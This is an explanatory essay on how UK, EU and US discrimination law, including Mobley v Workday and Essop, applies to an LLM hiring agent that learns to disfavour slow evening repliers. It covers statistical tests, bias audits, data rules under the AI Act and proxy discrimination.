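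An agent built on a language model seems to fit the exception. The model processes the CV, the reply, the instructions and the notes together, and the weight of one item can depend on all the others. For example, reply speed might matter only for applicants with little experience. A company can respond that the elements are separable because it can change the reply time, hold everything else constant and measure the effect. But if experiments can isolate the two-hour preference, the claimant can challenge that preference specifically, and if they cannot, she has grounds to challenge the whole process.

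The Equality Act has no equivalent clause. British claimants have less need of one, because *Essop* lets them challenge a whole test without dividing it up. EU law dealt with a similar problem through the burden of proof in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a pay system that employees could not follow. Congress did not add the American exception to the separate statute on age discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v City of Jackson* (2005) that the older and stricter reading still applies there, so claimants over 40 must identify a specific practice.

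### *Mobley v Workday*

In the leading American case on AI hiring software, the claim that has advanced furthest is about age. Workday, a Californian company, sells software through which employers receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. Workday denies the allegations and says that its customers control who is rejected.

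Mobley's first complaint failed because it did not show that Workday was an "employment agency", a category that federal law defines separately. His second succeeded in part in July 2024, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning one that acts on their behalf. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that Mobley had alleged employers delegated rejecting candidates to software that took part in the decision. Lin thought treating software and human decision-makers differently could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She again rejected the employment-agency theory, and she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Workday's alleged awareness of biased effects did not amount to intent.

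Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed without deciding whether the software was biased, since a court at that stage assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. She found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number and speed of the rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained it on biased data.

Mobley and Workday next disagreed about how to describe the practice being challenged. Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim, which required him to show that they were all in a similar position. Workday replied that no uniform policy existed, because each employer chose which features to switch on and the effect of at least one feature would vary with the employer's existing workforce. Lin sided with Mobley in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*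 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 16 May 2025). She found that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", namely the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. She reasoned that differences between employers did not rule out a unified policy, because in nearly every large disparate impact case the effect is greater in some units than in others.

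That description is narrower than any use of the software but broader than any single pattern in how it behaves. It excludes applicants whom the software filtered only by criteria the employer had chosen. But it covers several tools over more than four years, and Lin left the parties to work out what counted as a recommendation. She also applied a lenient test, "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and said Workday could later offer evidence that its system did not work in a unified way.

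Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the federal employment discrimination agency, which had backed Mobley in 2024, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private claimants can still sue over disparate impact.

Most of the 2026 rulings concerned who could sue and what evidence they could see. On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected her conditions. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, finds little new law in this order, but the order gave the plaintiff a reason to be more specific. The plaintiff's amended claim concerned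 signs of ill health such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 22 June, Lin let that claim proceed, holding that her earlier permission to amend covered it. She also let the California law claims proceed and dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

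The applicants had less success obtaining evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held on 29 May that lawyer-client confidentiality protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, this was because the records belong to the employers and Workday is not free to open the accounts that hold them.

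On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to run the case as a full class action, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to the summary of its filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now divides the "unified policy" into three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the features on different data and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.

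Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail everywhere, so failures at both kinds of employer are little evidence of whether the software made rejection more likely. Workday's point would be strong if it rested on rejection rates. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not contain it. For now the plaintiffs have described the practice broadly but have little evidence of its effect on the people it covers. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

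### Who applies the rule

Under section 19 the discriminator is whoever "applies" the PCP. The Equality Act forbids employers to discriminate in the arrangements they make for deciding whom to hire, so a company that uses an agent to screen applicants applies the agent's preferences, including any that came with the supplier's model. Connecticut has made a similar point explicit by barring employers, since 1 October 2026, from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

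The supplier may be liable as well. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin reasoned that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible. Likewise, Workday would not be responsible for criteria that an employer set itself, but it may be liable for what its own AI contributes. Her June 2026 ruling went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a supplier there is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not the employer is liable.

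The company did not choose the shortlisting agent's preference as a setting, and the supplier may never have trained it into the model. The preference probably came from the recruiters' reactions, which the agent stored in its notes. Mobley similarly alleges that one Workday tool learns that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' products. Lin left for a later stage the question of how much of any disparity came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms.

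In Britain, a legal agent who discriminates on an employer's behalf can be personally liable alongside the employer, and so can anyone who knowingly helps. A supplier that runs the screening as a service looks more like a legal agent than one that sells a program for the employer to run, but it is uncertain how a tribunal would classify either. A supplier that doesn't know about the two-hour preference would be unlikely to count as knowingly helping with it.

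Most rejected applicants who sue will therefore sue the employer, which will need evidence that the supplier may hold. The employer has to prove the justification itself, so it needs a contractual right to the records of each policy version, even if the supplier has agreed to pay any compensation.

### Wording the rule for the shortlisting agent

For the mother's claim, the two-hour preference is the best main description of the rule because it identifies what harmed her and focuses the company's justification on it. The policy version is a sensible fallback if she cannot prove the preference or the tribunal doubts that it was a distinct rule. Describing the rule as the use of an agent is too general, since the company could justify using one without explaining why she was rejected.

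The statement should name the company as the one applying the rule, because the agent is only the means. It should say who was subject to the rule and when, and tie the period to a saved copy of the agent. "Less likely" is safer than "refused", since the agent may have invited some slow repliers with strong CVs. The aim of prompt service stays out, because the company has to prove separately that the rule serves it. A workable version would read:

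> During the spring recruitment round, the company applied the following practice to everyone who applied for a customer-support job. Its shortlisting agent messaged each applicant in the evening and was less likely to invite to interview an applicant who took more than two hours to answer than a similar applicant who answered sooner. The agent's model, instructions, tools and notes were those in the dated copies the company kept for that round. In the alternative, the practice was to choose interviewees using that version of the agent.

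## Measuring the disadvantage

Once the rule has been put into words, the mother has to show that it puts women at a particular disadvantage and that it put her at that disadvantage too. Greece could hardly dispute that a height limit excludes more women than men. But nobody knows in advance whether a preference for quick evening replies disadvantages more women than men, so somebody has to count, and the result depends heavily on whom they count and over what period.

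### *Essop* and the gap nobody could explain

The Home Office required civil servants to pass its Core Skills Assessment before it would consider them for promotion to certain grades. Candidates sat the same test whatever the job, and those who passed took a second test specific to the post. In 2010 Pearn Kandola, a firm of occupational psychologists, reported to the Home Office that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates. If 60% of white candidates had passed, for example, about 24% of minority candidates would have. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The probability of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%. The cause was still unknown when the case reached the Supreme Court in 2017.

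Mr Essop, an immigration officer, and 48 colleagues brought claims. The Home Office argued that they had to prove the reason for the gaps in pass rates and then show that each of them had failed for that reason. An employment judge agreed, the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the claimants. Lady Hale found that none of the definitions of indirect discrimination since 1975 had required an explanation. She wrote that women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men and that no explanation for this is generally accepted, but that a job requiring a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

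She did require a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, both for the group and for the individual. Claimants commonly rely on statistics to show this, although she cautioned that a correlation is not itself a causal link. The Home Office feared that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would "coat tail" on the claims of others. She answered that an employer may prove that a particular candidate failed because he did not prepare or turned up at the wrong time, and that such a candidate was not harmed by the rule. The claims then went back to the employment tribunal.

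If *Essop* had been decided the other way, few people could sue over an opaque system. The mother would have had to prove why women answer the evening message later and that she was late for the same reason. If she challenged a whole policy version, she would have had to explain a model that its own engineers cannot fully explain, and the company would have benefited from not understanding its agent. She must still identify the rule she is challenging, though, which was not in dispute in *Essop*.

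Causation may be easier to test with an agent than with an exam. Lady Hale described the rule and the reason for its effect as "but for" causes, meaning that removing either one would remove the disadvantage. A company that has saved the policy version can delete the notes about reply speed, run the same applications through the agent again and see whether it invites more women. It can also resubmit the mother's application with an immediate reply. If the agent still turns her down in nearly every run, the company has a good argument that the two-hour preference did her no harm.

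### Who belongs in the pool

The pool for comparison consists of all the people the challenged rule affects, for better or worse. Lady Hale took this definition from the statutory code of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and added that identifying the PCP will generally identify the pool. Lord Justice Sedley had earlier called the choice of pool a matter of logic rather than discretion, and warned against drawing it so that it incorporates the disputed condition. In Mr Naeem's case, Lady Hale therefore kept all the salaried prison chaplains in the pool, including those appointed before 2002.

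For the two-hour preference, the pool is everyone who applied in the spring round and received the evening message. It includes people who never replied, whom the preference probably disadvantages most, though the company might prefer to leave them out. Counting only the applicants whom the agent rated as responsive, as the company might also propose, would build the disputed condition into the comparison. Counting every woman and man of working age in the region would include people the agent never considered. If the mother challenged the whole policy version instead, the pool would also include any applicants whom that version rejected without messaging them.

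Employers often want to restrict the pool to qualified applicants. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) lists this among several plausible pools for an online job advert, along with everyone who applied and everyone the advert could reach. The restriction is reasonable where the qualification is a separate requirement that nobody challenges, such as a permit to work, but circular where the agent decided who was qualified partly by reply speed.

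EU law also limits the comparison to what one body controls. Wachter and her co-authors explain that the EU Court looks for a "single source" that is responsible for the inequality and could restore equal treatment. Two employers that use the same supplier's agent would therefore probably have separate pools. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the American court was willing, at an early stage, to treat applicants to many employers as subject to one policy.

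### Three quarters of figures

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the company each quarter and receive the message. The agent invites 30% of the men every quarter, but it invites fewer women as it accumulates notes about quick repliers. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Quarter | Men invited | Women invited | Ratio of women's rate to men's | z-score | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
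|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 (30%) | 285 (28.5%) | 0.95 | 0.7 | 46% |
| Second | 300 (30%) | 250 (25%) | 0.83 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| Third | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) | 0.70 | 4.6 | about 4 in a million |

The ratio measures the size of the gap. The z-score measures how far the gap exceeds what chance would normally produce if the agent treated men and women alike. To calculate it, divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

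z = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)]

Here p is the invitation rate for everyone together. In the second quarter p is 0.275, so the standard error is 0.020 and the z-score is 0.05 ÷ 0.020, or 2.5. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if the z-score exceeds 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

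The second-quarter result depends on the choice of measure. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests potential disparate impact (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*). The agent's ratio of 0.83 passes. Yet the agent invited 50 fewer women than men, and a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one quarter in eighty. Both measures indicate a problem only in the third quarter.

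The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so it can also raise false alarms. If an employer has ten male and ten female applicants and invites three men and two women, the ratio of the invitation rates is 0.67, which fails the rule, although the z-score is only 0.5. Significance tests can flag very small gaps when the samples are large. With a million applicants of each sex, invitation rates of 30% and 29.8% give a z-score of 3.1, although almost no individual would notice the difference. A tribunal needs to know both how large the gap is and how likely it is to be real.

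The first-quarter gap of 1.5 points among 2,000 people is compatible with anything from a 5.5-point disadvantage for women to a 2.5-point advantage, so we cannot conclude that the agent was harmless then.

The choice of period can also hide the problem. Over all nine months, the agent invited 24.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.83, so the company could report that it passed the four-fifths rule for the year to date even though its third-quarter ratio was 0.70. If the second quarter were split into thirteen weeks, each would include only about 77 men and 77 women, and the typical weekly z-score would drop to about 0.7. Each counting period should cover one version of the policy, but a company that repeats the test often must also allow for the extra false alarms.

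### No fixed threshold in Britain or the EU

Neither UK nor EU law contains a four-fifths rule. Under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement had to be "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 requires only a "particular disadvantage". But Lady Hale noted in *Essop* that the smaller the group's disadvantage, the easier the rule is likely to be to justify. If the first-quarter gap is real, the company will find it much easier to defend than the third-quarter gap.

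The EU Court describes disadvantage with phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". The figures Wachter and colleagues found were usually the share of women among the people a rule disadvantaged. The Court accepted shares of 80%, 87% and 87.9% as evidence of discrimination, and an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably be quite insufficient.

That way of counting fails badly for recruitment. In the third quarter women made up 53% of the rejected applicants. Even if the agent had rejected every woman and still invited 30% of the men, that share would have been only 59%, because most men are rejected too. Wachter and her co-authors show that this way of counting also disadvantages minorities. In their example, a company with 100 white and 10 black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 black employees. If a rule is suspect only when most of the people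 it harms are black, this rule is no longer suspect once it also harms 10 of the white employees. They recommend comparing a group's share of the people who lose out under a rule with its share of those who benefit. In the third quarter women made up 53% of the rejected applicants and 41% of those invited, a gap of 12 percentage points.

The EU Court also disregards figures that reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena", and it may accept a smaller gap if the gap has stayed fairly constant for a long time. Both points help a company whose agent keeps changing, since it could argue that a preference that lasted six weeks was a short-term phenomenon. But the Court made these remarks about a national employment law, and an agent that decides thousands of applications in a few weeks can produce more data than many employers collect in years. A gap that widens for three quarters in a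 row also looks less accidental than a gap in a single month.

Claimants do not always need statistics. Courts in the EU have often preferred common knowledge and common sense, and Lady Hale cited the expectation that women will take more responsibility for the home as a typical reason for group disadvantage. A mother rejected by a firm with only forty applicants could argue that women usually look after children in the evening. She should also use figures if she can get them. In a case about ethnic origin and car loans, the EU Court required "a specific concrete comparison" instead of a general one.

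### Matched-profile audits

A company can test its agent before anyone complains by running a matched-profile audit. It submits applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually the name, and compares the decisions. Economists first used this method on human recruiters. In the best-known study, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2004, American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with the same CVs but African American-sounding names.

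Because the paired applications differ only in the cue, the method isolates the cue's effect well but misses any rule that works through something else. If an auditor gives the shortlisting agent pairs of applications headed "James" and "Emma", with both applicants replying within the hour, the agent will treat them alike. In real life the women who apply reply later, and the agent invites fewer of them. The auditor has shown that the agent does not react to women's names, which is useful evidence against direct discrimination but little evidence about indirect discrimination under section 19.

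Anzenberg and colleagues found racial differences in how language models scored job candidates. They took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, removed names, addresses and other personal details from the CVs, and asked the models to score each candidate's fit. The models did not see candidates' sex or race, which the candidates had declared themselves. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of each racial group that scored at least the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. Across the nine language models, the ratios ran from 0.64 to 0.81. By contrast, an earlier audit that they cite, which changed only the race or sex signalled by a CV, found no significant differences with two older models.

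The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and their own product had the best ratio, 0.96. The language models date from 2024 and 2025. Differences in relevant experience may also explain some of the gaps, since the CVs were real and not matched. That would matter to whether the company can justify a disadvantage, but not to whether one exists.

An auditor can adapt the method to the mother's case by changing the reply time instead of the name. If the agent invites the same applicant less often when the reply arrives after three hours, the auditor has shown that the agent applies the rule. The auditor can then use the quarterly figures and the reply times of real men and women to show whom the rule disadvantages.

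The agent must also be tested under realistic conditions. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) summarises Karvonen and Marks (2025) as finding that telling models to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. An audit that gives the shortlisting agent only CVs, without its accumulated notes or the evening message, could therefore miss disparities that arise when the company uses the agent.

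### Mistaking noise for bias

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, an auditor has to separate bias from this noise. *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark by Morla and colleagues for decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, corrects an error in its own first draft. For that draft, they gave each invented profile six names, chosen to suggest a white, black or Hispanic man or woman, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores. To estimate noise, they ran identical input twice and measured the difference. The spread across names was about 2.4 times the noise, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

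But the highest and lowest of six numbers lie further apart than two numbers do, even when all of them come from the same source. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. Morla and colleagues proved the general result. For k scores drawn from the same distribution, where F(x) is the probability that a score is x or lower, the expected spread is

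E[spread of k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The spread between the highest and lowest of k scores can only stay the same or grow as k increases. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average spread is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, a ratio of 2.25. A model with no bias would therefore appear to have a disparity more than twice the noise if the disparity were measured across six scores and the noise across two. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves one application in ten at random, six identical applications are 2.6 times as likely as two to not all get the same answer.

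The remedy is to compare the spread across six names with the spread across six runs on the same input. In the new data, 32 of 40 results were above the noise level under the faulty comparison, and 10 were under the corrected one. The researchers attribute those 10 to cases where a model's repeated runs were almost identical, so there was hardly any noise to compare against.

They also used a second test that can detect smaller effects. For each profile, a computer randomly reassigns the six scores to the six names 10,000 times to see how often chance produces average gaps between the groups as large as the observed ones. The data came from 7,909 decisions that four models made in June and August 2026. Of 34 combinations of model, field and style of instruction, four showed a consistent difference after an adjustment for the number of tests, all of them in hiring. White men's names scored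 lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, the model advanced 50% of the applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with black women's names. The ratio of those rates, 0.77, fails the four-fifths rule, but it rests on only 24 profiles, each run twice.

These results are weak evidence about agents in the sense used here, because each decision was a single answer from a model with no memory, and no tools ran, even where the instructions let the model ask for more information. Three of the four models also came from one company. The correction matters more than the findings, because an expert who compares many groups can easily make the same mistake in front of a tribunal. The ratios that Anzenberg and colleagues report also compare the lowest of seven racial groups with the highest, which exaggerates differences when some groups are small. The ratios do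 have margins of error, such as 0.77 plus or minus 0.07 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Comparing like with like

An overall gap in acceptance rates can arise because groups apply to different places. In the 1970s, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. When statisticians looked at each department, they found no significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

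Wachter and colleagues propose a measure for such situations, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares the protected group's share of the winners and losers among people who have some characteristic R in common, such as having applied to the same department. With women as the protected group and invitations as the benefit:

- A = women invited who have R ÷ everyone invited who has R
- D = women rejected who have R ÷ everyone rejected who has R

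A disparity exists for a characteristic if people who have it make up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted. Across six Berkeley departments, women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected, a clear disparity. When the shares are calculated for each department and then averaged, with more weight for departments with more applicants, women make up 42% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected, a slight advantage.

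Both sides can calculate the measure from the same records and see the size of the gap, which a significance test does not show. Wachter and her co-authors intend it as evidence for judges, not as a pass mark. They also warn against searching every possible characteristic for a disparity, since some small subgroup will show one by chance.

The main weakness of conditioning is that the result depends on the choice of R. If the company compares only applicants who replied within two hours, the gap between men and women may vanish, because the comparison already includes the disputed condition. Using the agent's own suitability score as R is less obviously wrong but has the same effect if reply speed feeds into the score. Conditioning can also move part of the justification to an earlier stage, where the claimant bears the burden of proof. The Berkeley calculation treats the number of places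 in each department as given, but a woman might have wanted to challenge how the university distributed them.

Wachter and her co-authors leave the choice of R to the courts. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues tried the measure, along with a technique for training fairer models, on three well-known datasets about criminal reoffending, income and law students. The technique performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that the legal fairness of a decision depends on the case and its justification. That supports using the measure as evidence but gives a court little help in choosing R. In the mother's case, the company could reasonably use the vacancy or a required language as R, as long as nobody challenges those requirements.

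### Holding the data that the test needs

The company cannot fill in the quarterly table unless it knows which applicants are women. Sex and age are ordinary personal data in EU law, but ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories" that organisations normally may not process without a specific legal ground. A company can therefore find it harder to test for race discrimination than for sex discrimination.

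The EU's AI Act originally provided such a ground only for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and to AI that is not high-risk. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The legislators reasoned that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do. The shortlisting agent is a good example, since its preference probably formed in the company's own notes, where the supplier could not have tested for it. The new text specifically covers systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens with those notes.

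Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities had urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the standard of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review. The company must also meet six conditions:

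- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company technically limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It strictly controls and documents who can see them.
- No other party receives or gains access to them.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
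- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Under the first of these conditions, a company has to explain why a matched-profile audit, which uses synthetic data, is not enough. It can point to the two-hour preference, which swapping names cannot reveal. The ban on access by other parties may stop the company from sending applicants' ethnicity to its supplier, even if only the supplier can run the tests. The company may have to run them itself and share only the totals.

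Article 4a gives deployers a permission and expressly does not impose a duty on them. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk obligations for many systems to 2027 and 2028. The legislators let the permission apply earlier so that providers could prepare. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate condition for monitoring equality of opportunity. It covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and an employer that relies on it may not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals.

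The deletion condition conflicts with the company's interest in keeping evidence, since someone may bring a claim after the company has corrected the bias. For each policy version, the company can keep the number of people considered and invited in each group, which is all it needs to calculate the ratio and the z-score. If a group is very small, though, even a count can identify someone. The company would then have to combine small groups, as Pearn Kandola did with the minority candidates in *Essop*, and could no longer measure the differences between them.

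## Finding proxies, and checking that the case is not direct discrimination

In the third quarter the shortlisting agent invited 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Before a company tries to justify a difference like this, it must check that the agent was not selecting by sex. An agent can select by sex openly, by marking down applicants with women's names, or through a proxy, a neutral feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Judges treat a rule based on a close enough proxy as direct discrimination, which mostly cannot be objectively justified.

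If the discrimination is direct, showing that the rule works does not help. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the EU Court ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. The exceptions are narrow. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) lists genuine occupational requirements among them and notes that customers' preferences do not qualify, so the company could not defend a preference for men by proving that its callers like male voices.

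### A rule that matches sex exactly

Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went swimming at a council pool. She got in free and he had to pay, because the council gave free entry to anyone who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim of direct discrimination, reasoning that the council had set the same condition for everyone and had not acted because of his sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) a majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the ruling was that the council's motive was irrelevant and the question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

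British judges now cite the case as authority for a test of "exact correspondence". As Weerts and colleagues explain it, everyone whom the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, who had to pay while women of the same age got in free.

The two-hour preference fails this test. In the third quarter, 60% of the men and 40% of the women replied within two hours, so 400 of the 1,000 slow repliers were men.

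The mother might instead argue that, "but for" her sex, she would probably not have been putting children to bed. Weerts and colleagues give two reasons why this is unlikely to work. First, judges do not treat "but for" as the whole test. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their relationship ended, and she argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. She lost because the reason for the dismissal was the break-up, and her sex was only part of the background. Second, Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between criterion and characteristic, whereas a probable link is enough for indirect discrimination. Here the link is only probable, since some fathers reply late and some mothers reply at once. If that were enough for direct discrimination, nearly every indirect case would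 become a direct one.

### The EU Court's "inextricable link"

The EU Court finds direct discrimination when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, and it has applied this idea more loosely than the British judges apply theirs. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, reviews the cases, including these:

| Case | Rule | Who lost out | Inextricable link? |
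|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Turning down a job applicant because of pregnancy | Only women | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Survivor's benefit for spouses only, where same-sex couples could not marry | All same-sex couples | Yes, if their position was comparable with marriage |
| *Hay* (2013) | Leave and a bonus for employees who marry | All same-sex couples, and opposite-sex couples who chose a civil partnership | Yes |
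| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Identity checks on car-loan customers by country of birth | People of many ethnic origins | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | No visible signs of any belief at work | People of every belief | No |
| *Müller* (2021) | No large signs of belief at work | Mainly people whose religion requires such a sign, such as a headscarf | Possibly |

The rules in *Hay* and *Müller* also affected people outside the protected group, so neither would meet the British test for direct discrimination. The deciding factor in *Hay* seems to have been that same-sex couples could not meet the condition. *WABE* and *Müller* date from July 2021, so British tribunals may consider but need not follow them.

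Parviainen suggests that a court should look at two proportions: the protected group's share of the people the rule disadvantages, and the share of the protected group that the rule shuts out entirely. The closer either is to 100%, the more likely the link, although the EU Court has set no threshold. For the two-hour preference, the first proportion is 60%, because 600 of the 1,000 slow repliers were women. The second is below 60%, because 600 of the 1,000 women replied slowly but the agent still invited a few of them.

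The two approaches give different results in a well-known example. An audit of a CV-screening system found that the system associated good performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. A preference for Jareds shuts out nearly all women but also most men, so women are only slightly more than half of those it disadvantages. Parviainen thinks the link to sex is inextricable because no more than a handful of women could ever benefit. Under exact correspondence, a direct discrimination claim would fail because the preference also disadvantages the many men with other names. A preference for lacrosse players is harder to treat as direct discrimination under either approach, since some women play lacrosse and most men do not.

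### *CHEZ* and the reasons behind a rule

A rule can be direct discrimination because of the reason behind it, as well as because of overlap. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters out of reach in districts with a large Roma population, citing damage and illegal connections there. Although the rule did not mention ethnic origin, the EU Court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it "for reasons relating to" ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had.

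*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) offers a similar test for British law, under which discrimination is direct if the organisation counted a person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat them badly. A manager who introduces a reply-time rule to keep mothers out discriminates directly under both tests, however many men the rule also excludes.

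Nobody introduced the shortlisting agent's preference, so the company has no minutes or emails explaining it, but it does have the agent's notes. If the agent noted that quick repliers did well in interviews, that points to reply speed as the basis for the rule. If it noted that people with young children are slow to answer and best avoided, that would suggest that family life, and perhaps sex, had shaped the rule.

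### Whether a learned proxy can be direct discrimination

Most scholars have analysed learned proxies as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth challenged that view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022). Kelly-Lyth's later article sets out the two ways they think an algorithm can discriminate directly.

One way a system can discriminate directly is by using an inherently discriminatory criterion. Kelly-Lyth argues that if a system gives a lower score to an applicant who attended a girls' school, the employer is as liable as if its staff had deducted five points by hand, whatever the staff were thinking. The other way resembles a manager's unconscious bias, which already counts as direct discrimination in Britain. Suppose biased managers hired mostly men, and a model trained on their decisions learns to prefer traits common among men. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth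 would treat that preference as the managers' bias in automated form. The best argument for their view is that an employer with no defence for a biased manager could otherwise obtain one by training software to copy him.

Weerts and colleagues consider only criteria that are inherently discriminatory, and they distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. A criterion has proxy capacity if it is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. Proxy use means that the criterion significantly influenced the result, even if it was not the main influence. Several features can have proxy capacity together when none has it alone. For example, a school that once took only boys may now have many female graduates, but a rule preferring its graduates above a certain age would favour only men. The shortlisting agent clearly uses reply speed, but reply speed lacks proxy capacity.

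Parviainen takes the argument furthest. If nobody can examine a model's training data, applicants could argue that real-world data presumably reflect past prejudice, and a court could then presume direct discrimination when the system disadvantages a protected group. Parviainen accepts that this goes further than *CHEZ* and that employers may be unable to remove every trace of protected characteristics from their data. The approach seems too broad, because it would put almost any system built on a general language model under suspicion as soon as its outcomes differed between groups.

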